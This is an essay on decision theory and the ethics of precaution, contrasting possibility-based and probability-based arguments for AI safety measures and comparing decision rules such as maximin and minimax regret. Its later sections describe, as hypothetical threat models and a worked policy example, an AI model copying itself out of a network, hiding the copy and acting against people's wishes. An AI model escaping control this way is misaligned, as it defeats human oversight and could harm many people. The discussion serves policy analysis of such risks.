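# Possibility and Probability in Arguments for AI Safety Measures

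## What is the difference between arguing from possibility and arguing from probability?

AI safety measures are laws, company policies and technical precautions meant to stop artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. These harms range from help with a biological weapon to human extinction. The largest have never happened, so advocates of safety measures can't argue from how often they have occurred in the past. In a possibility argument, the advocate says that a measure is justified because a bad outcome could happen, or because nobody has ruled it out. In a probability argument, the advocate says that the bad outcome is likely enough to justify the measure, given how bad the outcome would be and the measure's drawbacks.

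People use both arguments in disputes over three practical decisions. Legislators and developers set compute thresholds, the amounts of training computation above which legal or voluntary duties apply to a model. They also set deployment gates, the conditions a model must meet before anyone releases or uses it. Developers also write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

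Someone who says "this model could help a terrorist" may be arguing from possibility, meaning only that no one has shown otherwise, or from probability, meaning that the chance is high enough to worry about. An opponent's reply that the chance is one in a million may be a good answer to the argument from probability, but it does not answer the argument from possibility.

### The two argument forms

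Written out, a possibility argument for a measure M against a catastrophe C looks like this:

1. Without M, C could happen, or nobody has ruled it out.
2. C would be extremely bad.
3. M would prevent C, or at least make it harder for C to come about.
4. Therefore, we ought to adopt M.

The conclusion does not follow, because the premises are just as true of a measure that takes a company one afternoon as of a measure that closes every data centre on Earth. But people can usually repair an invalid argument by adding premises, as the philosopher Betz (2016) points out in *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, and whether the repaired argument is any good depends on what they added. A possibility argument needs a plausibility bar, which determines which possibilities count, and a decision rule, which determines what to do about those possibilities and how much to give up in doing it. Maximin, the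 rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, is the best-known candidate for the decision rule, and some versions of the precautionary principle would also serve.

A probability argument has more parts:

1. Without M, the probability of C is p; with M, it is a smaller number, q.
2. C would do harm of size H.
3. M costs K.
4. (p − q) × H is greater than K.
5. We ought to adopt a measure if its expected benefit is greater than its cost.
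6. Therefore, we ought to adopt M.

This argument is valid, but it is hard to assign values to its variables. Its advocate assumes there is enough evidence for p and q to defend them against people who would choose different numbers. The advocate also assumes a way of valuing H and K on a single scale, though H might be deaths and K delayed medicines.

Suppose that C would do 5,000 units of harm and M costs 30 units. If M cuts the probability of C from 2% to 1%, its expected benefit is 0.01 × 5,000, or 50, which exceeds the cost, so M passes. If M cuts the probability from 0.5% to 0.25%, its expected benefit is only 12.5, so it fails. The verdict depends on whether the initial probability is 2% or 0.5%, a difference few people have much feel for.

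It can be hard to tell which argument someone is making. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) discusses a proposed treaty on artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. Governments that signed it would give up activities that materially advance toward ASI, "due to the uncertainty as to when further progress would produce ASI". The paper lists the consequences of an error on each side, without probabilities. If governments wrongly refuse to sign and go on building, the result is human extinction. If they wrongly halt, they may forgo economic, military, scientific and medical benefits, and fall behind any country that ignores the treaty. The treaty's wording is compatible with both kinds of argument. A head of government who signs because the next advance might be fatal is making a possibility argument,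 and needs to supply a bar and a rule. One who signs in the belief that each advance has a one-in-fifty chance of producing ASI is making a probability argument, and needs evidence for that figure.

### Risk and uncertainty

The fifth premise of the probability argument relies on expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A bet that wins 100 with probability 0.3 and loses 20 with probability 0.7 has an expected value of 30 − 14, or 16. This calculation requires the probabilities, and much of the theory in this area is about what to do without them.

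The word "risk" causes some confusion here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five common technical meanings. The word can mean an unwanted event, the event's cause, its probability, or its probability multiplied by its severity. In decision theory it has a narrower use: people decide "under risk" when they know the relevant probabilities, and "under uncertainty" when they don't know them or know them only in part.

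The economist Frank Knight made this contrast famous in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He spoke of risk when we know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar cases, either by calculation or from past statistics, and of uncertainty when we cannot form such a group, usually because the situation is close to unique. Writers now call this kind of uncertainty Knightian. The legal scholar Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, describes it as being able to imagine the outcomes but not assign probabilities to them, and thinks that AI may be an example. He lists 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% as possible answers to how likely AI is to produce horrific harm within fifty years, and doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing among them.

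Under what Sunstein calls bounded uncertainty, people know only that a probability lies within a range, say above 1% and below 10%. A range of 1.99% to 2% is close to ordinary risk, where the probability is known, while a range of 1% to 99% is about as useful as no range. Sunstein concedes that regulators rarely face uncertainty without any bounds. Someone arguing from probability can therefore sometimes do without an exact figure, because a range is enough if the measure is worth taking even at the lowest probability in it.

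Deep uncertainty is a broader notion. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, what the probabilities are, or how to value the outcomes. The DMDU Society, an association of specialists in such decisions, also includes disagreement about which consequences to consider. If one expert firmly puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another at 90%, a minister who has to listen to both is in deep uncertainty, even though neither expert feels uncertain. Governments cannot always wait for such disputes to end. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes from the history of the internet, consumer products and energy that policymakers must often act under uncertainty.

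Some economists deny that Knightian uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman held that we can treat people as if they attached a numerical probability to every conceivable event, since their choices reveal the odds they would accept. Sunstein replies that an observer could also work out probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but nobody would base regulation on them. The reply seems right, at least for the argument from probability, which requires a number that there is reason to believe, not just any number that can be extracted from somebody.

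Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, observes that experts have made mistakes before, and that for a non-expert the chance that they are wrong may account for most of the danger. A government that receives a precise estimate from a laboratory is therefore still deciding under uncertainty unless it is sure the laboratory is reliable.

### What "possible" can mean

How plausible a harm must be in a possibility argument depends on what the advocate means by "could happen". For example, the claim that an AI model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen is logically possible because it contains no contradiction, but so is the same claim about a pocket calculator. If nobody has tested the model, the claim is also consistent with what we know. If testers have seen the model correct a novice's mistakes at the difficult steps of the lab work, the claim has a credible mechanism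 behind it.

Logical possibility is of little use in policy because nearly everything is logically possible. Most serious possibility arguments start from consistency with what we know, which philosophers call epistemic possibility. Katzav (2025) reports in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science* that, on the standard definition, a proposition is epistemically possible if and only if we do not recognise that our knowledge excludes it. This definition has the awkward result that more is possible for people who know less.

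The Large Hadron Collider shows how low a bar this can be. While CERN, the European physics laboratory, was preparing the collider, physicists seriously discussed whether it might create microscopic black holes that would swallow the Earth. A safety group answered that there was no consistent physical account on which such black holes would be stable and draw in matter. Betz considers the collider presumably safe, but notes that the group had dealt only with the accounts people had thought of, and there might be others. So in the strictest sense nobody has ruled the disaster out, and anyone who treats that as sufficient reason for precaution would have had to leave the collider switched off.

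Betz finds the opposite mistake in the 2001 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The panel took its range for future sea level rise entirely from climate models that did not represent the melting of the polar ice sheets. Nobody had shown whether a larger rise was possible, and a planner who ignored everything outside the range would have mistaken this lack of proof for proof that a larger rise was impossible.

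A credible mechanism is a more demanding standard. To meet it, someone has to describe the steps that would lead to the outcome and give evidence that such steps can occur. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whom Sunstein quotes, proposes a similar standard when he asks decision-makers to consider only "credible threats". Katzav likewise argues that a climate prediction should count as possible only if it overlaps with the real potentialities of the climate system. His example is the collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of ocean currents. Climate models from around 2010 produced a collapse in this century only if modellers added about ten times as much fresh water as the best estimates of what had caused past collapses. No one knew how far this flaw distorted the forecasts, so no one could give a trustworthy probability. But fresh water had stopped the currents before,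 and Katzav thinks it would be irresponsible to leave a collapse out of the assessment.

A sceptic may object that if "credible" just means "not too unlikely", the possibility argument contains a rough probability estimate, which its advocate should state. This objection has some merit. But the example of ocean currents suggests that people can have good evidence that something can happen and very poor evidence of how often it happens. A standard based on mechanism requires only evidence that it can happen.

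The bar for taking a possibility seriously also tends to drop as the stakes rise. Hansson imagines checking a revolver carefully, concluding that it is empty, and saying that he knows it is unloaded. If someone then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he may reasonably refuse and begin to talk about uncertainty again, even though he has learned nothing new about the revolver. Advocates of AI safety measures can likewise cite higher stakes when they take seriously a possibility that they would ignore in a spreadsheet program, but they still have to explain how far the bar should drop.

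### Clarke and Furedi

The names for this contrast come largely from two sociologists, who judged it very differently. In *Worst Cases*, Clarke (2005) contrasted "possibilistic" thinking with the more familiar "probabilistic" kind. A probabilist asks how likely a nuclear plant is to melt down, while a possibilist asks what would happen if it did. Clarke complained that modern societies equate probabilistic thinking with reason, and he thought people should do more worst-case thinking.

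Lee Clarke did not want to abolish probabilities. In the publisher's *An Interview with Lee Clarke*, he says that air passengers know both that crashes are extremely rare and what a serious failure at thirty thousand feet would mean, and that it is reasonable to worry about both. His other example is life insurance, which sensible people buy although they will probably not die today. This is an odd example because insurers know a great deal about death rates, so a buyer can defend the premium with an ordinary probability argument. Largely the same argument would have justified preparing for the 2005 flooding of New Orleans, which Clarke himself calls "predictable and predicted". These cases support giving large losses their full weight, but they don't justify acting with no idea of the likelihood. Clarke's later article, *Possibilistic Thinking* (2008), presents the approach as a complement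 to probabilistic thinking that does not ignore likelihood.

Furedi (2009), in *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment*, describes a shift from probabilistic to possibilistic thinking and regards it as a disaster in its own right. Furedi argues that people who ask what can possibly go wrong can always answer "everything", and that they soon treat whatever can go wrong as likely to go wrong. They then stop asking for evidence, and may even count its absence as a sign of danger.

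Furedi has two main examples. One is the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000, which led governments and firms to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. This is weaker evidence than Furedi supposes, since we would expect a quiet New Year whether the fear was exaggerated or the repairs worked. The invasion of Iraq is a better example. President Bush argued for war by saying that America could not wait for final proof of the threat, which might come as a mushroom cloud. He was arguing from possibility, with hardly any bar for how plausible the threat had to be and a decision rule that took little account of the harm and expense of the war.

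That is a serious objection to possibility arguments that lack the two premises. It is less clearly an objection to Clarke, whom Furedi attacks by name, because Clarke wanted both kinds of thinking. Their remaining disagreement is largely about institutions. Clarke thinks officials neglect worst cases, while Furedi thinks they are obsessed with them.

### A regulator's choice

A small example shows the difference between the two arguments. A regulator must decide whether to release a new AI model, hold it for tests, or ban it. The model is either safe or dangerous. The value of each result is as follows.

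| Option | If the model is safe | If the model is dangerous |
|---|---:|---:|
| Release | 1,000 | −10,000 |
| Hold for tests | 900 | −500 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are invented. Holding a safe model loses 100 because its benefits arrive late. Holding a dangerous model is worse than banning it because tests cost money and something may go wrong while they run. A ban gains and loses nothing, whether the model is safe or dangerous.

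The table does not include the probability that the model is dangerous. Someone arguing from probability will want to know that probability before choosing a row, while someone arguing from possibility will point to the −10,000 and ask whether anyone has ruled it out.

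## When is a bare possibility a reason to act?

Suppose nobody has ruled out the −10,000 in the regulator's table. Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, asked whether such a possibility is reason enough to act. He was writing about an earlier dispute over nanotechnology, the engineering of matter on the scale of molecules. Critics warned of mind-control implants and of self-replicating machines that replace the human race. Enthusiasts promised cheap solar energy and tiny devices that clear blocked arteries. Nobody knew whether engineers could ever make these things, so nobody could give them a meaningful probability, and both camps argued from what might happen.

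Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, uses the term "mere possibility argument" for reasoning that judges an action only by what it could lead to. In the negative version, an action A can lead to an outcome B, B would be bad, and therefore nobody should do A. In the positive version, B would be good, and therefore somebody should do A.

Some of these arguments are good. In Hansson's example, a visitor to an arms factory puts a new pistol to his head for fun, and someone tells him to stop because it might be loaded. He should listen, since he gives up only a joke by stopping. Now suppose someone wants to stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs to a diseased organ, because they might turn out to be toxic after years of use. This argument is much less persuasive, since the devices might also cure diseases better than existing treatments do.

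Anyone with a little imagination can produce mere possibility arguments without limit. For example, almost any action might start a social conflict that ends in war. Hansson warns against considering only the possibilities that somebody happens to have mentioned, and against choosing those that support a conclusion already reached. In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020), Hansson adds that the selection is especially likely to be unbalanced if wealthy or passionate groups have mobilised on only one side.

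### Hansson's five steps

By 2011 Hansson had worked out a procedure for assessing these arguments:

1. Search for possibility arguments that point in different directions.
2. Use science to make the arguments more specific, or to refute them.
3. Apply two symmetry tests, to see whether an equally good argument supports the opposite conclusion.
4. Weigh how serious the surviving arguments are.
5. Look for a course of action that people could defend in retrospect.

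The scientific step rules out more possibilities than one might expect. In 1969, some people feared that polywater, an alleged form of water, would turn ordinary water into more polywater and so destroy all life on Earth. Some proposed precautions, but the chemistry was highly implausible, and researchers soon showed that polywater did not exist. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism is harder to rule out completely, because no study can prove that the vaccine has never contributed to autism in any child. But researchers have found no difference in autism between vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and nobody has proposed a plausible mechanism. Hansson points out that, in the same weak sense, it is also possible that strawberry ice cream causes autism or that the vaccine protects against it. Parents can disregard all of these possibilities.

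Physicists also had a better answer to fears about the Large Hadron Collider than their review of black hole theories. Particles from space have been hitting the Earth at the same or higher energies for billions of years without destroying it. That record is evidence of safety even from mechanisms that nobody has thought of. AI developers can't appeal to a similar record, because advanced AI models don't occur in nature.

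### Betz on kinds of possibility

Often science neither refutes a possibility nor makes it precise. Gregor Betz has proposed a vocabulary for these cases. As the climate scientist Curry (2019) summarises it, a possibility is verified if someone has shown that it is consistent with relevant background knowledge, and unverified if someone has described it but nobody has shown it to be either possible or impossible. Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, stresses that verifying a possibility does not mean showing that it will come true. Falsifying one, however, does mean showing that it is false, given what we know.

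Verifying a possibility is harder than it sounds, because the whole story has to fit with what we know. A suspect could have been in London at nine o'clock or in Edinburgh at ten past nine, but not both. Similarly, testers who watch an AI model copy itself out of a replica of a company's network have verified that it can get out of a network like that one, but not that it could survive a determined effort to remove it.

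It seems reasonable to take less drastic action on an unverified possibility than on a verified one. If nobody has checked whether a model can copy itself, that is a good reason to run the test, and perhaps to delay release until the results are in, but a poor reason to close the company. A verified possibility belongs in the regulator's table, where a decision rule can take account of it, although how much to give up because of it remains an open question. Ignoring unverified possibilities is still unsafe, and the climate panel made that mistake in 2001. Betz himself wants policymakers to expect surprises from major flaws in their list of possibilities.

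Katzav thinks Betz's standard is too demanding to use in practice. He would count a prediction as possible if it is consistent with knowledge that approximates the basic way things are, and he would rank some possibilities by how remote they are. This relaxation looks sensible for AI, because nobody is going to check a story about an escaped model against everything known about computer networks and the people who run them.

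### The symmetry tests

Under Hansson's test of alternative effects, the objection that an action A can lead to a bad outcome B fails if A can also lead to a good outcome that is at least as plausible as B and at least as important to bring about as B is to avoid. Hansson's example is the fear that armies will attack each other with insect-sized flying robots. Such robots could equally gather intelligence, which might prevent a war if countries that know more about each other are less likely to fight. A critic can answer that terrorists might also use the robots, and a defender can reply that the robots would make it harder for terrorists to hide. Hansson does not resolve this dispute, but he values the test because it makes people examine their assumptions.

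An objection that A might lead to B fails the test of alternative causes if refraining from A can lead to an outcome that is at least as plausible as B and at least as important to avoid. Often that outcome is B itself. Critics of nanotechnology feared a "nano divide" between people who have it and people who don't, but any useful new technology could create such a divide, including whichever one received the research money instead. Enthusiasts' promise of cheap desalination has the same problem. Until someone outlines how nanotechnology would desalinate water, it is just as plausible that biotechnology would do it.

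If the two outcomes are equally important, the tests only cancel the original argument and give nobody a reason to go ahead with A. If people cannot tell which of two outcomes is more plausible, Hansson treats the two as equally plausible. He words it this way to avoid bringing probabilities in "through the backdoor", and to stop people from relying on bare possibilities when there is evidence that one outcome is likelier.

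Betz calls these symmetry arguments weak and preliminary because more elaborate considerations will make them obsolete. That is true, but most public arguments about new technology are also preliminary, and it is useful to know which ones need more evidence before anyone acts on them.

### Seriousness and hindsight

To weigh the remaining arguments, Hansson considers whether the danger is new, whether its spread would be unlimited in space and time, and whether it would interfere with a complex system that is in balance. Such features make a mistake harder to foresee and repair. The scientific step has to come first because these features don't show whether the danger is real. Polywater, for example, would have had all three if it had existed.

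The last step is what Hansson calls hypothetical retrospection. Decision-makers imagine looking back from each possible outcome and ask whether they could still defend their choice given what they knew when they made it. A bad outcome does not by itself make the choice indefensible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a similar standard for responsible decisions from the philosopher Christian Munthe.

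Biologists arguably met this standard in the 1970s. In July 1974, soon after the first successful experiments in modifying DNA, they voluntarily put off some of the work, and at a conference in February 1975 they agreed to resume it with safeguards. Hansson says there is now massive evidence that they were right to resume. The pause was defensible too, because it was short and they used it to study the dangers.

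In another of his examples, countries around the world responded to HIV in the early 1980s by banning men who have sex with men from ever giving blood. Governments could defend a lifelong ban in 1983, but better blood tests later made it unnecessary, and many countries still had one in 2020. Officials therefore need to reassess a precaution for as long as it lasts.

### Manson and Pascal's wager

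The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 1999 that one popular possibility argument defeats itself. According to this "catastrophe argument", the mere possibility that an activity will cause a catastrophe is enough to justify stopping it. Manson noticed that this has the form of Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, argued that we should believe in God because a believer risks only some wasted time, while an unbeliever risks eternal punishment. The essay *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* gives a standard objection that many religions promise eternal bliss to believers and eternal punishment to everyone else, so Pascal's reasoning supports all of them.

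Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, describe a sharper version in which, for all anyone knows, God rewards people who proportion their beliefs to the evidence and severely punishes those who believe in order to stay out of trouble. Manson argues that precautions are in the same position, since any precaution could itself lead to catastrophe in the long run. An advanced AI model might destroy humanity, but a ban on such models might leave humanity without the one machine that could have deflected an asteroid. If the bare possibility of catastrophe were enough to require action, we would have to both ban the models and allow them.

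Manson's objection amounts to Hansson's test of alternative causes, applied to arguments whose standard of plausibility is so low that some opposite catastrophe always meets it. The objection does not depend on the size of any probability, unlike the worry about tiny probabilities of vast harms that people also name after Pascal.

But if the objection applied to every possibility argument, it would rule out good ones too. Somebody could tell the visitor in the arms factory that, for all he knows, a god will destroy the world unless he pulls the trigger. He would be right to ignore this and still worry that the pistol might be loaded, because pistols sometimes are and there is no comparable evidence about the god.

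This is the usual reply to Manson. Gardiner also excludes invented threats by requiring that threats be credible, a condition he adds to John Rawls's conditions for choosing by the worst case. Franklin, in *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory*, observes that philosophers like to invent gods with strange motivations, but safety engineers at nuclear power plants do not have that freedom. Without invented threats, there is less reason to expect the possible harms of acting and of not acting to be equal. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, case studies of past regulation show that they typically are not.

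### The puzzle about credible threats

The reply depends on how plausible an outcome must be to count, and Sunstein raises a puzzle about requiring plausibility at all. If we can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic, we can assign it a very low probability, yet Gardiner's principle is meant for situations in which nobody has reliable probabilities. Sunstein suggests Gardiner must mean that we sometimes know the chance of a bad outcome is trivial.

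This is coherent, because someone may be sure that the chance of the vengeful god existing is less than one in a billion and have no idea whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% or 40%. But the sceptic was right to suspect that calling a possibility "credible" relies on an unstated, rough judgement of its probability.

One response is to state openly how probable a threat must be to be considered. *Why De Minimis?* (Adler 2007) describes the de minimis criterion, a common feature of American risk regulation, under which officials determine whether an outcome's probability is above or below some low threshold. An advocate of AI safety measures could likewise propose to consider only threats with a probability of at least one in a million. The advocate would then need evidence that the threat meets this threshold, which is easier to find than evidence for an exact probability.

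The philosopher David Resnik separates plausibility from probability. He considers a threat plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, such as a precedent, a close analogy or a good fit with what we already know. He accepts that a threat can be plausible even if we think it almost impossible. Everyone understands how they could win the lottery, for example, but hardly anyone should plan for it. This suggests that plausibility is better suited to deciding which threats to examine than how much to spend on them.

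Neither response shows how much evidence of harm the principle should require, which Turner and Hartzell call the threshold problem. If the slightest indication of harm is enough, every risky activity qualifies. If regulators demand strong evidence, the principle no longer applies to the uncertain cases people wanted it for.

### A worked example: escape and the race

In an invented example, a government must decide whether to make its leading AI developer stop training more capable models for a year. Supporters of the pause argue that an advanced model could escape control, meaning it copies itself to computers its developer cannot reach and keeps acting against people's wishes. Opponents argue that a pause could hand the lead to a reckless developer abroad, whose own model would then escape.

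Further possibilities soon complicate both positions. If training continues, the new models might help researchers contain dangerous ones, but the reckless developer's spies might also steal them and give it the lead. A pause might persuade the rival to pause as well, or it might end in a sudden jump in capabilities when the leading developer uses a year's worth of stockpiled chips.

The scientific approach is to break each story into parts that someone can check. For a model to escape, it must be able to copy itself out, it must try to, and people must fail to stop it. Testers can investigate the first two parts in a sealed network, but nobody can rehearse a worldwide hunt for an escaped model. The race argument works only if the rival is close enough to take the lead within a year, carries on while the leader stops, and has worse precautions than the leader. A government can gather evidence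 on all three conditions.

The arguments for and against the pause are symmetrical as long as each rests on a bare possibility. Nobody has ruled out either an escape or the loss of the lead, and in both stories nobody controls the model in the end. By the test of alternative causes, the bare possibility of escape is no reason for the pause, because the same thing could happen with the pause in place. Nor is the possibility of losing the lead a reason against it, because a theft could have the same effect without a pause.

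Evidence of escape would not break the tie. Suppose testers watch the leading developer's model copy itself out of the sealed network and hide the copy. This supports the case for a pause, but it also supports the case against one, because the rival's model is dangerous in this way only if advanced models can escape. Opponents who rely on the race argument have already accepted that advanced models can escape.

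Evidence about how the two developers differ decides between the two arguments. If the rival is three years behind and cannot catch up in one year, the pause will not give it the lead, and the escape argument holds. If the rival is a month behind, refuses to pause and does not monitor its models, while the leader has caught every escape attempt in tests, the race argument is stronger. If the leader's monitoring is as bad as the rival's, it matters much less who is ahead, but a pause by the leader alone may delay the danger by only a month.

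An escaped model would meet all of Hansson's criteria for seriousness. It would be new, nothing obvious would confine it to one country or one decade, and it could disrupt financial markets and power grids. Both sides therefore have a reason to treat an escape as more serious than the ordinary harms of delay, such as later medicines and lost profits, which are familiar and more limited. The criteria don't favour either side, because both fear an escape.

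Finally, the government can ask which policies it could defend in hindsight. If it let training continue after testers had seen the model get out, and the model then escaped, the lack of a probability estimate would be a weak excuse. A fixed one-year pause would also be hard to call careful if the government ordered it despite reports that the rival was a month behind, and the rival's model escaped. The government could more easily defend a pause that ends if the rival refuses to match it, with work on containment continuing in the meantime. It could also defend letting training continue until a model gets out in a test, then stopping immediately. To choose between these two policies, it would need some idea of how fast the rival is catching up and how often the safeguards fail.

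## When is it reasonable to choose by the worst case?

Suppose the regulator has good evidence that the new model could be dangerous, so the −10,000 belongs in the table, but nobody can agree on a probability. Maximin needs no probability, but it is more cautious than the main alternatives, and a regulator who used one of them might not ban the model.

### Four rules for the regulator

Under maximin, the regulator compares only the worst results: −10,000 for release, −500 for holding the model for tests, and 0 for a ban. The regulator therefore bans the model, and would do so even if the benefits of a safe model were worth a million instead of 1,000.

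Minimax regret counts missed benefits. The regret of a choice is the difference between its result and the best result that any option would have produced in the same circumstances. If the model is safe, releasing it was best, and a regulator who banned it missed out on 1,000. If the model is dangerous, banning it was best, and a regulator who released it is 10,000 worse off. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

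| Option | Regret if the model is safe | Regret if the model is dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Release | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Hold for tests | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| Ban | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The regulator now holds the model. But adding an option that the regulator rejects can change this choice. Suppose an official suggests banning the model and also spending heavily to protect hospitals and power grids from similar models. This is worth −1,500 if the model is safe and 800 if it is dangerous. Its largest regret is 2,500, so the regulator rejects it. But 800 is now the best available result for a dangerous model, which raises the largest regret of holding to 1,300. The largest regret of a ban alone is still 1,000, so the regulator bans the model. The ban would stop being acceptable if the rejected option were removed. This violates a principle that *Deep Uncertainty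 and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) describes as perhaps the most central in the abstract theory of choice: an acceptable option should stay acceptable when other options are taken away.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between the best and worst results. The chooser gives a weight w between 0 and 1 to the worst result and the remaining 1 − w to the best. A weight of 1 is the same as maximin. Release scores 1,000 − 11,000w, holding scores 900 − 1,400w, and a ban scores 0. The regulator releases the model if w is below about 0.01, bans it if w is above about 0.64, and holds it for values in between.

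These are also the formulas for expected value, with w in place of the probability of danger. They match because the table has only two columns and no option does better if the model is dangerous than if it is safe. A regulator who says that the weight expresses caution rather than an opinion about the model will therefore make the same choices as someone who maximizes expected value and believes that the probability of danger is w. With more than two possible outcomes, the two methods can differ, because the Hurwicz rule uses only the best and the worst.

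In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a rule called maxmin expected utility for people who know something about the probabilities but not enough to settle on one. The chooser finds each option's lowest expected value across all the probabilities considered reasonable, then picks the option whose lowest value is highest. Suppose the regulator thinks the chance of danger is between 0.1% and 20%. Release and holding both have their lowest expected values at 20%, where release is worth 0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 10,000, or −1,200, and holding is worth 0.8 × 900 − 0.2 × 500, or 620. A ban is worth 0 at any probability, so the regulator holds the model.

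As Stewart explains, this rule is equivalent to maximising expected value when the range is a single probability, and to maximin when the range covers every probability from 0% to 100%. In the regulator's case, the 0.1% has no effect on the decision, so a developer could not change it by proving that the chance of danger might be as low as one in a million. The developer would have to persuade the regulator that the chance could not be as high as 20%.

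Stewart also discusses a two-step version. The regulator keeps only the options that are best at some probability in the range, then applies maxmin expected utility to them. A ban is best only if the chance of danger is above about 64%, so the regulator discards it, and holding beats release. The philosopher Paul Bartha and his co-authors prefer to avoid catastrophe first and maximise expected value afterwards. If only the −10,000 counts as a catastrophe, they would discard release and then need a probability to choose between holding and banning.

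### Rawls and Gardiner

The political philosopher John Rawls made maximin famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what place they would have in it, and argued that they would choose by the worst case. He did not recommend this for most decisions. In passages that Sunstein quotes, Rawls calls maximin "a rule of thumb" for special circumstances and gives three conditions for using it:

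- People cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or are extremely unsure of them.
- The chooser cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The rejected options have outcomes that one can hardly accept.

Rawls thought that the case for maximin was clearest when all three conditions held to the highest degree.

Stephen Gardiner used Rawls's conditions in 2006 to reformulate the precautionary principle. He imagines a choice between two options: in one you either receive $100 or are shot, and in the other you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the probabilities, it seems foolhardy to risk being shot for an extra $50. Gardiner concludes that people should take precautions against the worst case whenever Rawls's conditions hold and the threat is credible.

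He thinks climate change qualifies. The climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage may be catastrophic, and the world economy can manage the cost of stabilising emissions. He says the same of genetically modified crops, and the social theorist Jon Elster made a similar case about nuclear power in a 1983 book. Sunstein remarks that crops and nuclear power now look badly out of date as examples. Elster's book also dismissed sun, wind and water as "interesting side options". It is hard to judge how much we would lose by giving up a technology when we can't foresee how it or its alternatives will develop.

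*There is no core to precaution* argues that no single rule or formula can capture precaution, and so rejects Gardiner's whole project. Even if that is right, his conditions are still useful for deciding when one particular rule, maximin, is sensible.

### Does AI meet the conditions?

Human extinction is plainly an outcome one can hardly accept. But maximin favours a precaution only if its worst case is better than those of the alternatives. The table assumes that a ban never does any harm. Suppose a foreign rival would release an equally dangerous model during a permanent ban, but not during a short delay. The worst result of the ban would then also be −10,000, and a regulator using maximin would hold the model instead.

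Whether anyone can assign probabilities depends on the harm. Testers can count how often a model gives dangerous instructions in response to a standard set of requests, but they have no way to count how often advanced AI escapes human control and destroys civilisation. Maximin is therefore easier to justify for extinction than for more familiar harms, unless someone can produce a trustworthy estimate of the probability of extinction, or at least a narrow range.

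It is much harder to claim that people care little about the gains. Sunstein says eliminating the worst cases from AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, points out that most people are happy for AI research to continue, even when they know some scholars consider it an existential danger, because they hope for fewer traffic deaths, less pollution and more accurate diagnoses.

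Supporters of a long pause can reply that it only postpones these gains, whereas extinction would end them forever. This is a good reply to someone who wants AI to make humanity richer eventually, but not to a patient who will die before the pause ends. Even a temporary halt to AI research therefore fails Rawls's condition unless it is short or the delayed benefits would be small.

The condition is easier to meet for measures that give up less. If the regulator can only release the model or hold it, maximin favours holding, and the regulator gives up at most 100 to avoid a possible loss of 10,000. That is close to the case Rawls had in mind. If a ban is also available, maximin favours the ban, and if the model is safe, the regulator gives up 900 that holding would have secured. Under Rawls's conditions, anyone who cares about the 900 has a reason not to use maximin here. An advocate who argues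 from the worst case therefore has to show that the specific measure proposed would sacrifice little, and a general claim that AI could be catastrophic doesn't show this.

### Sunstein's four objections

Sunstein considers four objections to using maximin when probabilities are unknown, in what he regards as ascending order of force.

Sunstein begins with the objection that the argument is trivial. If people can remove an unknown danger of catastrophe for a dollar, they clearly should pay it. Real disputes are about much more burdensome precautions. To remove the worst case from every pandemic risk, governments might have to order people to stay at home indefinitely. He largely accepts this objection. Defenders of maximin would have to drop Rawls's condition about gains to use it in such cases, and Sunstein thinks it far from obvious that they should.

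Since Rawls first wrote, economists have also objected that maximin makes sense only for people with infinite risk aversion. Suppose one option offers a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a 0.0001% chance of something terrible, while the other offers a 60% chance of something very bad and a 40% chance of something just short of terrible. Maximin requires you to take the second option, which seems absurd. Sunstein replies that the objection is wrong because the example gives probabilities, and defenders recommend maximin for cases without them. He accepts a version of the objection for cases where people know that a probability is low. If the chance of disaster is between 0.02% and 0.05%, a regulator who insists on eliminating it whatever the cost is far too cautious.

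He most firmly rejects Friedman's view that people's choices always reveal a probability. Besides the example of his Labradors, he gives one of an urn with 250 balls, some blue and some green. You win $1,000 if you draw a blue ball and lose $1,000 if you draw a green one. You may decide to play, but nobody can learn from your decision how many balls are blue.

The last objection is that complete uncertainty is rare, and Sunstein concedes this. If regulators can give a fairly narrow range, Gardiner's principle no longer applies. But Sunstein adds that exotic cases do arise and that we are living with some of them.

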